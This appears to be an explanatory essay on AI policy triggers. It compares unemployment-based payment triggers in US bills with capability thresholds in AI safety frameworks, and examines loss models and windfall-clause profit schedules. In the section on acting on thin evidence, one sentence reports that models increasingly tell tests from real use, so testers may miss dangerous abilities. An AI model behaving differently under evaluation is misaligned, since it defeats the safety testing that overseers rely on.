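# Economic triggers and capability thresholds for AI policy

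## What a policy trigger is

A policy trigger is a standing rule that starts, changes or ends a policy when an indicator passes a threshold. The people who write the rule choose the indicator and threshold in advance, usually before they know whether the event they fear will happen. Governments have long run parts of their unemployment benefits this way. Lawmakers and AI companies now propose triggers for artificial intelligence, most of which are either economic triggers or capability thresholds. An economic trigger depends on a figure such as profits, unemployment, wages or growth. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI system calls for safeguards, review or a halt.

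A bill before the US Congress includes an economic trigger based on unemployment. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced on August 6, would tax large AI companies to fund public jobs. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), while unemployment is 5 percent or less, companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Above 5 percent, the rates would rise with unemployment.

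Several AI developers have put a different kind of rule in their published safety frameworks. Before releasing a new model, staff test whether it could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. If it could, and the company lacks the safeguards that its framework lists for that level of ability, the company stops the release and sometimes the training too. The rule doesn't use economic statistics, so it can halt a model before it earns any revenue. The House tax, by contrast, can stay at its lowest rate even as models become more capable, as long as people keep their jobs.

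### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger has an indicator, the thing someone measures, and a threshold, the level that prompts action. In the House bill, the indicator is the unemployment rate, and in the company rule, it is a test result.

Most economic triggers also need a persistence condition, which sets how long the level must hold, so that one unusual month does not trigger a national program. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz has planned a bill that would start a government-wide response if unemployment exceeds 5.5 percent for two quarters. Capability thresholds often don't need a persistence condition, because a model that has shown a dangerous ability once has that ability. Staff who repeat the test do so to check the result, not to see whether the ability lasts.

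Someone then has to decide whether the conditions are met. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* notes that the House tax would follow the Bureau of Labor Statistics' unemployment rate. The Bureau does not pay the tax, whereas under a safety framework the company usually judges its own model.

A trigger sets off a response, such as a payment, a tax rate or a halt, and may also have an off-switch, the condition that ends the response. Without an off-switch, the response runs until someone repeals it or a set date arrives. A set date can be a poor substitute. In the summer of 2020, a federal supplement of $600 a week for unemployed Americans expired on schedule while unemployment was still about 10 percent.

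### A worked example from unemployment insurance

The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) contains an ordinary trigger with no mention of AI in it. Senator Ron Wyden and six colleagues introduced the bill on July 16, 2025, and it went to the Finance Committee. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a federal law of 1970 adds further weeks when unemployment is high. The bill would rewrite the conditions for those further weeks. Its most interesting condition works like this:

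| Part | In the 2025 bill |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The national unemployment rate, seasonally adjusted and averaged over the latest three months for which every state has figures |
| Threshold | At least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average in the preceding 12 months |
| Persistence condition | None of its own; the three-month average does that job |
| Deciding body | The Secretary of Labor determines the rate, and the monthly jobs report must state whether the trigger is on |
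| Response | 13 more weeks of benefits, at federal expense |
| Off-switch | The average has fallen for at least two months running, is below 5.5 percent, and is less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger first fired |

The trigger responds to a rise in unemployment, so its threshold depends on how low the rate has been. If unemployment has been as low as 3.5 percent, the trigger fires at 4.0 percent, a rate that would be considered good in most years. The formula is close to the Sahm rule, a recession signal that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 to start stimulus payments automatically.

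The conditions for turning the trigger off differ from those for turning it on. Suppose the trigger fires when unemployment averages 4.5 percent, and unemployment then climbs to 7 percent before falling. The extra weeks can end at 5.4 percent, well above the rate that started them, because unemployment is now falling. If unemployment levels off instead, the trigger stays on indefinitely. The 1.5-point condition matters only if the trigger fired below 4 percent; otherwise the 5.5 percent ceiling is the stricter test. The U.S. Senate bill also keeps benefits from switching on and off too quickly. An extended period lasts at least 13 weeks, and workers with unused weeks can keep drawing them for up to six months after it ends.

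The bill also has cruder triggers. According to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025), the same 13 weeks become available if the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 5.5 percent, in the state or the nation, or if the insured unemployment rate is at least 5 percent. The insured rate is the share of workers covered by the system who are claiming benefits. The 13 weeks rise to 26, 39 and 52 when unemployment reaches 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 percent.

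Wyden has since applied the idea to AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents a draft successor that would again lengthen benefits in downturns and add "Transition Wages" for workers who retrain after AI displaces them.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the event a trigger is meant to catch and the moment the trigger fires. It has four parts:

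detection delay = time for the effect to appear + time to measure it + time the level must persist + time for the deciding body to act

A hypothetical example shows how these add up in the Senate bill. Unemployment has been 4.0 percent for a year, then rises by 0.2 points a month from January, reaching 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and then 4.8 percent in April. The three-month average is 4.4 percent in March and 4.6 percent in April, so the trigger's 4.5 percent threshold is crossed on April's figures, which come out in May, about four months after the rise began. If unemployment instead jumps from 4.0 to 5.5 percent in January, the average rises by half a point at once and the trigger fires on January's figures. Averaging delays the response to a gradual rise but barely delays the response to a sudden one, which is probably preferable.

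Schatz's two quarters would add about half a year in either case.

These calculations leave out the first delay, between the event and its effect on the indicator. If the event is an AI system becoming able to do a certain job, unemployment rises only after employers have bought the system, made it work and laid people off. That may take years, and shortening the delay requires a different indicator rather than better statistics.

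Both measurement and action pose particular problems when AI is the cause. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six pending bills, leaves open whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilot schemes, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if the effects came quickly. Speed matters because even a timely trigger is of little use if the program it activates takes two years to hire staff.

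### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fail by firing without the event, which is a false alarm, or by not firing when the event happens, which is a miss. The Sahm rule produced what looks like a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when it crossed its half-point threshold and no recession followed. The design of the House tax on AI companies allows false alarms, since an ordinary recession would raise the rate even if nobody had lost a job to AI.

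Misses are harder to notice because nothing happens. Suppose unemployment rises steadily from 4 percent by 0.4 points a year. The lowest average of the preceding 12 months rises with it, so the gap never reaches half a point and the Senate bill's moving trigger never fires. The flat 5.5 percent trigger would fire, but only late in the fourth year. This matters because AI could plausibly cause a slow loss of jobs.

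According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, the extended benefits law of 1970, which is still in force, has played a very limited role in recessions because of flawed triggers, so Congress has stepped in nine times with temporary expansions. One flaw is a "look back", which requires the insured unemployment rate to be high compared with earlier years as well as high in itself. In a long slump the earlier years are bad too, so the extra weeks of benefits can stop while people still need them. The 2025 bill would remove that comparison. Its new trigger would use a look back to turn benefits on, where it helps, but not to turn them off.

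The insured rate also misses unemployed people who don't apply for benefits. Equitable Growth reports that benefit claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment. It also cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. An indicator based on claims therefore depends on application forms and state rules as well as on lost jobs.

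Drafters can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or lengthening the persistence condition, but either change brings more misses and a longer delay. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For example, if a false alarm triggers thirteen unnecessary weeks of unemployment benefits, the money still goes to people who are out of work.

### Which indicators move first

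Leading indicators change before an event, and lagging indicators change only after it. The candidate indicators for AI fall into a rough causal order, which is easiest to see by following one model.

An AI developer first spends money on researchers and computing power. Some months later, tests show what the resulting model can do. Internal use by the developer's own staff comes next, often before any customer has seen the model. Sales follow, and then profits, if revenue ever exceeds the cost of building and running models. Employment and wages shift as customers reorganize their work. Growth in the whole economy comes last because it requires many firms in many industries to make the same changes. Most of the delay occurs during diffusion, the spread of a technology from its makers into ordinary use.

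The order has exceptions. Employers may lay people off because they expect AI to replace them, before it can. Equitable Growth observes that employers already blame AI for layoffs whether or not the evidence supports the claim, so employment figures may change early, and for reasons other than AI replacing workers. Some economic growth also comes early, because data center construction counts toward national output as it happens.

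Economic triggers can take effect early, because spending on AI comes before any test of its abilities. Governments could also measure some of that spending without much trouble. Leddy describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would tax data centers with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies electricity use of about 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The tax is flat and has no trigger, but a trigger could be based on the same meter readings.

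Spending is a flawed trigger because it reflects what developers hope their models will do. It would give a false alarm if a company poured money into a model that disappointed, and it would miss a large gain in ability that came from a cheaper training method with no rise in spending. Data center spending also pays for a great deal of computing unrelated to frontier AI.

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with. Sales of AI services rise after the systems become capable enough to be worth buying, but before the job losses that may follow. The distinction matters most in a capability jump, a large rise within months in what AI systems can do, before their use has spread. Spending, test results and internal use would already have moved, while profits, employment and growth might have changed little from the year before.

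### Why legislators fix rules in advance

The usual reason for setting a trigger in advance, rather than leaving legislators to decide when trouble comes, is speed. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026), from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group, cites the spring of 2020, when new benefit claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. The previous record was 695,000. By then, NELP says, it was too late for sweeping changes to a system the group already knew was broken. Speed also matters for the wider economy, because benefits support spending in a downturn and do less good if they arrive late. A fact sheet from Senator Bennet's office (2024) says an earlier plan aimed to "automatically stabilize the economy when it deteriorates".

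In March 2020, Congress passed a very large relief act within weeks of the first shutdowns, but it could not rebuild the state offices and computer systems that had to pay the money out. The need for speed is therefore a better argument for preparing the response in advance than for automating the decision, at least when the emergency is obvious. Automating the decision is more valuable when the emergency develops slowly or is disputed.

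Advance rules also let people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth argues that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the bill's tax will raise little revenue, and if it is right, the country will need the money. This is a good argument for triggers in general but only a fair one for this bill, because its lowest rates apply even at full employment. AI companies that sold a great deal without putting anyone out of work would still owe the tax.

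Another reason to commit to a policy in advance is that people may no longer favor it when the time comes to act, even if it looked best to them beforehand. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A developer can easily promise a halt for a model that does not exist yet, but halting is much harder once the model is finished, the money is spent and a competitor is about to release its own.

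One objection to triggers is that nobody can foresee the next crisis well enough to write a rule for it. Drafters base their indicators and thresholds on past events. Equitable Growth argues that unemployment insurance, which was designed for temporary downturns, would fall short if AI restructured the labor market, even if the system were reformed and its triggers fired promptly. Discretion lets officials look at causes, weigh evidence that no formula includes, and size the response to the problem. Rules also bind less tightly than their supporters might like, because Congress can repeal a trigger and a company can rewrite its own framework shortly before it would apply.

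The objection is much weaker for payments if the rule sets a minimum. Under the Senate bill, Congress could still add to the 13 weeks once it understood the situation, and people would receive payments in the meantime.

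## Why payments and safeguards have different deadlines

A trigger fires in time if its response takes effect before the harm becomes permanent. The latest acceptable date is therefore:

deadline for firing = date the harm becomes permanent − time the response needs to take effect

How long a policy can be delayed depends on the harm it addresses. A state that owes a laid-off worker nine months of benefits can still pay the full amount. But if an AI developer adds safeguards nine months after someone used its model to make a biological weapon, they can't help the people who have already died.

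### The argument from reversibility

That contrast supports an argument for timing distributive policy (payments, taxes and public stakes) differently from safety policy (safeguards, testing and halts):

1. A government can partly make up for late income support by paying what it owes.
2. Nobody can undo some of the harms that an unsafe AI system might cause.
3. Safety policy therefore has to start before the harm is visible, while distributive policy can wait until it is.
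4. So the two need different indicators. Payments can follow lagging indicators, such as unemployment, but safeguards need leading ones, such as test results.

Another reason for safety policy to start early, given in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), is that good safeguards take a long time to build. One example is security strong enough to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. If that security takes a year to build, the capability threshold has to trigger the work a year before a thief would want the model.

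### A simple loss model

A simple model adds the cost of false alarms to the cost of delay:

expected loss = (probability of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm) + expected unrecoverable harm during the delay

Statisticians use almost the same sum to decide when a stream of noisy readings shows that something has changed. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Shiryaev was the first to study which alarm times minimize it. His version is the probability of a false alarm plus a weight times the average delay. If the change has the same chance of arriving in every period, the best rule is to sound the alarm once the probability that it has already happened passes a fixed level. That level should be lower when the weight on delay is heavier.

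Shiryaev's sum adds the same penalty for every month of delay, as does the continuous-time version in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026). A constant penalty suits delays in a monthly payment better than delays in responding to a pathogen, because a pathogen's damage grows as it spreads.

Two cases with a nine-month delay show how much the weight can differ. All the figures are illustrative.

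Suppose a household is due $2,000 a month but gets nothing for nine months. The government then owes it $18,000, which it can still pay. If the household borrowed each missing payment on a credit card at 2 percent a month, it also owes about $1,900 in interest, which the government could cover too. A loss counts as unrecoverable only if money can't repair it.

In the second example, a model in public use has a 1 percent chance each month of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one for nine months is 0.99^9, or about 91.4 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 8.6 percent. Safeguards that arrive in the tenth month reduce the risk from then on, but they can't reverse a catastrophe that has already happened. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss from the delay is about $8.6 billion.

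The $8.6 billion loss from the unsafe model should be compared with the loss across all households whose payments are late, not with one household's $18,000. If a million households wait nine months, the government owes them $18 billion, and if a tenth of that represents irreversible harm, the loss is $1.8 billion. For five million households, the loss would be $9 billion, more than the $8.6 billion from the unsafe model. Late payments can therefore do as much harm as late safeguards. But a government can still reverse most of the harm from late payments, and can see it building up. Three months into a delay, officials can find people who are short of money, whereas when safeguards are late, they can't see that the public has avoided harm only by luck.

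The model also shows how sure officials should be before they act. Suppose they think the danger is real with probability *p*, and one more month would settle the question. Acting now wastes the cost of a false alarm, *F*, if there is no danger. Waiting adds a month of unrecoverable harm, *H*, if there is. Acting now is better when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

For the unsafe model, *H* is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a month. If a needless one-month halt would cost $50 million, officials should act once they are about 5 percent sure. For a million households, *H* is 10 percent of $2 billion, or $200 million a month. If a needless month of payments would waste $1 billion, officials should wait until they are about 83 percent sure. In practice, waiting a month seldom resolves the uncertainty, and officials gain less from waiting when evidence comes in more slowly.

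### What back pay does not repair

The figure of a tenth was a guess, and it affects how sure officials must be before paying. If half the harm from late payments were beyond repair, they would need to be only 50 percent sure.

States took very different lengths of time to process unemployment claims in spring 2020, which provides some evidence of how delays affect households. JPMorgan Chase compared 19,708 households that had lost jobs at about the same time but received their first benefits in late March, late April or late May. Households that got the money soon after losing work cut their spending no more than employed households did. Those that waited two months cut it by 20 percent relative to the employed, or about 2.25 percent for each extra week. The sample leaves out people without bank accounts, who probably fared worse.

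Spending jumped when the late benefits arrived, so households had postponed some of it. They can put off a car repair for two months, but they still need to eat. *Association Between Receipt of Unemployment Insurance and Food Insecurity* (Raifman, Bor and Venkataramani, 2021) followed 1,119 adults who lost work in the pandemic. Unemployment benefits were associated with a 35 percent relative decline in food insecurity and a 48 percent decline in eating less for lack of money. NELP's *The Unemployed Worker Study* also found less housing insecurity among recipients, and reported that workers still face late decisions after the pandemic rush. Both studies compare recipients with non-recipients, who may differ in other ways, rather than prompt payment with late payment, but they give an idea of what households go without while they wait.

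Disability insurance offers a closer test, because the US government does pay it retroactively. Successful applicants can receive up to 17 months of back-dated benefits, without interest. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) estimates the effect of waiting by using the fact that local offices assign applicants more or less at random to examiners, some of whom work faster than others. Among applicants who won benefits at the first decision, each extra month of waiting lowered later employment by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year, or 4 to 5 percent. The effect lasted for at least six years after the application, despite the back pay.

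However, the damage may have come from being out of work rather than from lack of money. Autor and colleagues attribute the effect to time out of the labor force, and disability applicants have a strong reason not to work while they wait, since a job would weaken their claim. A late payment might do much less harm if people could receive it whether or not they worked. The finding is at least a good reason not to design an AI benefit that makes people stay out of work to qualify.

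Some losses are harder to reverse. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020) counted about 48,000 people (1.3 percent of those appealing) who filed for bankruptcy while appealing a denial of disability benefits between 2014 and 2019, and 109,725 (1.2 percent) who died before a final decision between 2008 and 2019. GAO cautions that the bankruptcies and deaths may have been unrelated to the disability. Some people in poor health would have died even with a faster decision, and GAO did not estimate how many bankruptcies or deaths one would have prevented.

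Back pay makes up for support that is weeks late, but only partly for support that is months late and not for support that is years late. The harm from delay also builds up gradually, so payments have a soft deadline.

A national trigger can be slow only if ordinary benefits reach each person quickly and last until the extra help arrives. In the earlier worked example, the Senate's unemployment trigger fired about four months after unemployment began to rise. In a state that pays regular benefits for 26 weeks, workers laid off at the start would still have about two months left, so the extra weeks would arrive in time. In a state that pays for only 12 weeks, they would have had no benefits for over a month.

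### Lost bargaining power

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, objects to waiting on political grounds. He argues in *AI Is Moving Fast* that once a few companies have grown extraordinarily rich and displaced workers across the economy, it will be too late to make them share their wealth. A government that planned to make up late payments afterward might then be unable to raise the money.

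Workers could lose influence because companies with more money can spend more on politics, and because employees whom a company no longer needs can't threaten to strike. Few workers have much power to strike now. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to unions and that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionized.

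Bores's campaign is weak evidence for the objection. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums, used money from AI billionaires to try to defeat him. Fortune (2026) reports that he lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, whom party leaders supported. The field was crowded, and nobody knows how much the money affected the result. Bores had also co-written New York's AI safety law, so the donors may have cared little about his plan to share wealth. The race does show that AI billionaires were already funding political groups before any mass loss of jobs.

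Mass unemployment might instead strengthen the demand for sharing, since unemployed people vote. Congress acted quickly in March 2020, but it did so by borrowing, which meets much less resistance than taking shares or profits from particular owners.

The objection is more about when a law passes than when its trigger is met. Bores's own plan would start payments only after economic triggers are met, so a legislature could pass it early and payments could still start late. The remaining danger is that companies get the law repealed before payments start. That would be harder if the public already owned the assets, which is one reason some proposed funds need their money early.

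Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks even the debate is premature. He calculates in Semafor that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget, to solve a problem that hasn't appeared. A law with a trigger avoids most of that cost unless the problem does appear. The government would still have to find the money then, and a plan to raise it by taxing AI companies would work only if those companies were as rich as Bores expects.

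### Harms that nobody can undo

The claim that some AI harms are irreversible is easier to defend. Deaths are the plainest case, and the release of a model's weights is another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it without monitoring. A capability threshold triggered the day after such a release comes too late for that model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least withdraw it.

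Many AI harms, however, can be limited after the first incidents. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is good at fraud, to which banks would probably respond by spending more on detection, perhaps using similar AI. He therefore looks for abilities that, despite such countermeasures, would create a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. For harms below that level, governments can often wait to see what goes wrong and then respond, as they do with most products.

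### Acting on thin evidence

Safety policy that starts before harm is visible will sometimes turn out to be unnecessary. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

Several developers faced the dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, so the safeguards may have been unnecessary, but they caused fairly little disruption because customers still got the models. Halting the models on the same evidence would have been far more disruptive.

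Some of the harm from a needless halt is also permanent. If a model would have helped to develop a drug a year sooner, ending the halt won't help the patients who die during that year. Karnofsky counts delayed benefits among the downsides of safeguards and accepts that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cause, which is a high bar. False alarms also damage a company's credibility, so after two needless halts it will have trouble persuading its staff and investors to accept a third. The loss model leaves this out because it treats each alarm separately.

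A deeper objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want firmer evidence before governments act, including the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider estimates of catastrophic AI risk meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Their objection applies to the 1 percent a month used above. A reader who thinks 0.01 percent is more realistic will calculate an expected loss of about $90 million over nine months instead of $8.6 billion, and may reasonably prefer to wait.

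Casper and colleagues reply that a good record proves little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. These examples are somewhat one-sided because the warnings turned out to be right. A fair count would include warnings that turned out to be wrong, which people tend to forget.

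Their proposal is more persuasive than their history. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring AI developers to be more transparent about their systems. These rules do little harm if the alarm is false, so under the loss model governments can adopt them early, on weak evidence. A halt would do much more harm if the alarm is false, so it needs a stronger reason.

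Acting early doesn't guarantee that the trigger will fire. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. The formula for expected loss doesn't protect against such a miss, because the delay never ends.

### Slowing AI to protect jobs

Some policies aim to protect incomes but need to start early. Brookings distinguishes "buffers", such as unemployment insurance, from "brakes", which slow automation to give people time to adjust. In 2025, for example, Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would protect media workers and truck drivers.

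A brake has a distributive aim, but an unemployment trigger would suit it badly. Unemployment rises only after employers have replaced people, and few employers would rehire them just because the government had begun to slow automation. A brake needs an earlier indicator, such as employers' plans. Some state bills would require employers to assess the effect on jobs before they introduce technology that changes core duties, and officials could count those assessments.

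Acting on plans would produce many false alarms, since plenty of new software never puts anyone out of work. Needless brakes also do harm. If AI could provide decent counseling to people who can't afford a therapist, a ban would leave some of them with no counseling at all. If a brake comes too late, people who lose their jobs can still receive payments and often find other work, although the disability study suggests that a long spell without work has lasting effects. So a brake has an earlier deadline than a payment, but acting on thin evidence is harder to justify for a brake than for a safeguard against biological weapons.

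Illinois avoided the timing problem by using no trigger, so its ban burdens residents whether or not AI threatens the jobs it protects. A tax on automation, which Bill Gates suggested almost a decade ago, would be less restrictive. It would slow the change and raise money to retrain workers, so it would still do some good even if it came too early or too late.

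## Profit and growth triggers

Profits are among the later figures to change when AI improves, so they are a better trigger for payments than for safeguards. A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI firm to give away a share of its profits if they rise above a very high level. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at Oxford University, develops the idea in detail. It addresses an unlikely future in which AI makes one or a few firms richer than any company in history, while perhaps leaving many people unable to find work. Firms would sign voluntarily but would then be contractually bound to pay.

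### How a windfall clause works

The firm signs its contract with a distributor, an organization that would receive the money and use it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues leave much of the distributor's design open. They think it should probably work worldwide, and it could either fund whatever does the most good or concentrate on people whom AI has harmed, such as those who lost their jobs. They don't settle whether every country should get an equal share or poor countries should get more. They suggest keeping the distributor honest through outside reviews, written reasons for its main decisions, and perhaps elections for some of the people who run it.

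The clause measures a firm's yearly profits, before income tax, as a percentage of gross world product, the sum of all countries' yearly output. A fixed dollar threshold would go out of date, because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be fairly ordinary after decades of growth, and AI could make that growth much faster.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule as an illustration. The dollar amounts are based on gross world product for 2025, which was $118.35 trillion according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), which uses World Bank data.

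| Profits as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Share owed on profits within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $118 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.8 trillion | 50% |

The brackets are marginal, like those of an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. A firm that has reached 1 percent and earns one more dollar owes 20 cents of it. If the 20 percent rate applied to all of the firm's profits once it crossed that threshold, the extra dollar would cost it about $226 billion, and it would have a strong incentive to stay below the threshold.

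The 1 percent rate is close to what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. Its main purpose is to get the firm used to paying and the distributor used to spending while the sums are small. A firm that has paid for years will also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding. The 20 percent rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate, so a firm with windfall profits would in effect pay tax twice.

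### The schedule applied to current profits

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had earned about 0.06 percent of gross world product in 2018 and would have owed nothing.

The AI boom has since lifted a technology company over the line. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that AI developers use, reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At that pace it would earn about $261 billion a year, or 0.22 percent of gross world product. If it had signed the clause, it would owe:

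1% × ($261.2 billion − $118.35 billion) = $1.43 billion

That is about half a percent of its profits. Nvidia would have to earn 4.5 times as much to reach the 20 percent bracket.

| Case | Yearly profits | Share of gross world product | Owed under the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, fiscal year 2026 | $120.1 billion | 0.101% | $17 million |
| Nvidia, latest quarter times four | $261 billion | 0.22% | $1.4 billion |
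| Hypothetical firm | $1.18 trillion | 1% | $10.7 billion |
| Hypothetical firm | $2.37 trillion | 2% | $247 billion |
| Hypothetical firm | $11.8 trillion | 10% | $2.14 trillion |

Multiplying one quarter's net income by four is rough, but Nvidia also earned $58.3 billion and $59.7 billion in the previous two quarters, so it had passed the 0.1 percent line with a quarter of its fiscal year left. Net income is also, strictly speaking, the wrong figure because it is after tax. Operating income, which is before tax but excludes investment gains, was $77.5 billion for the quarter. Four quarters at that level would raise the payment to about $1.9 billion.

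How world output is measured matters more. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates 2025 output at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates but $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Nvidia would owe only $0.5 billion using the larger figure. A contract would have to specify one measure in advance.

The money would also come late. FRED last updated its 2025 figure on June 30, 2026, so under a clause that used that series, a firm whose profits soared in January 2025 might have made its first payment about 18 months later.

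The leading AI developers would owe nothing under the $118 billion threshold. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Non-cash charges for changes in fair value made up $72.4 billion of that, so much of the loss results from accounting rules. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter and had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion, so it would be far below the threshold even if it had no costs.

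OpenAI is further from making a profit. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026) and spent about twice that, according to a calculation in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

A firm that is still making losses pays nothing, however capable its models are. The schedule also treats each year separately, so if OpenAI lost money for five years and then earned a windfall, it could not deduct the earlier losses, as companies often can with taxes. Investors who had funded those losses would probably ask for this rule to be changed.

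So far, the largest profits from AI have gone to a supplier, Nvidia. A clause that only Anthropic and OpenAI signed would have raised no money. Nvidia's profits come from data center spending, so they are no better a sign of what AI can do than that spending is. An earlier conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Nvidia has shown that a company can reach at least the 1 percent bracket by selling equipment to firms still looking for those breakthroughs.

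### Why profits can lag behind ability

A developer with a much better model may report no profit for years because it spends its revenue on building the next one. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, almost four times its gross profit of $2.2 billion. OpenAI forecasts that it will break even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $441 billion. Either company could quickly become more profitable by investing less, but it would risk falling behind its competitors.

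Competition also holds down prices. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one version of its GPT-5.6 model by 20 percent and that of another by 80 percent, while rivals, including makers of open-weight models, were catching up.

Suppose a model can do a job that a person would charge $1,000 to do. If only one company has such a model, it might charge $800. If a rival offers something nearly as good for $50, the company has to charge about $50 too, and its customer saves $950. The model is equally capable in both cases and poses the same threat to the person who used to do the job, but the developer's revenue is 16 times higher in the first. Customers' gains may go into their own profits, spread over thousands of firms each far too small to reach the threshold, or into lower prices for everyone.

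A profit trigger therefore responds to concentrated gains and never fires if competition spreads AI's benefits widely. That suits a policy meant to share one firm's windfall, but not one meant to help people who lose their jobs, since they may need help just as much when the savings go to their former employers.

### Why a firm would sign early

The clause commits a firm to giving up money if it earns a windfall, so signing costs least when a windfall seems remote. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in which case it would owe about $488 billion every year from then on. With future costs discounted at 10 percent a year, the expected cost of the promise is about $649 million, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

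In return, the firm might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about such things, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize its assets. These benefits would start when it signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars would not necessarily violate directors' duty to shareholders, because American courts would judge it by its expected cost at the time of signing. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at about $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them.

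The cost is low largely because 2060 is so far away. If the same windfall began in ten years, the expected cost would be $17 billion, or $170 billion with a 10 percent chance of winning it. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that firms would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved. Anthropic and OpenAI now have tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue, so signing may soon stop being cheap for them.

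Firms can also abandon commitments to share their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's cap on investors' returns as a precedent. The cap limited OpenAI's first backers to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would have gone to its nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A contract with an outside distributor should be harder to escape than a rule in a company's own structure, if the distributor can afford to sue.

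### A model of joining and staying

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use game theory to study when firms would join a windfall clause and whether they would stay in it. They add the clause to an older model of a race to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes most aspects of society irreversibly.

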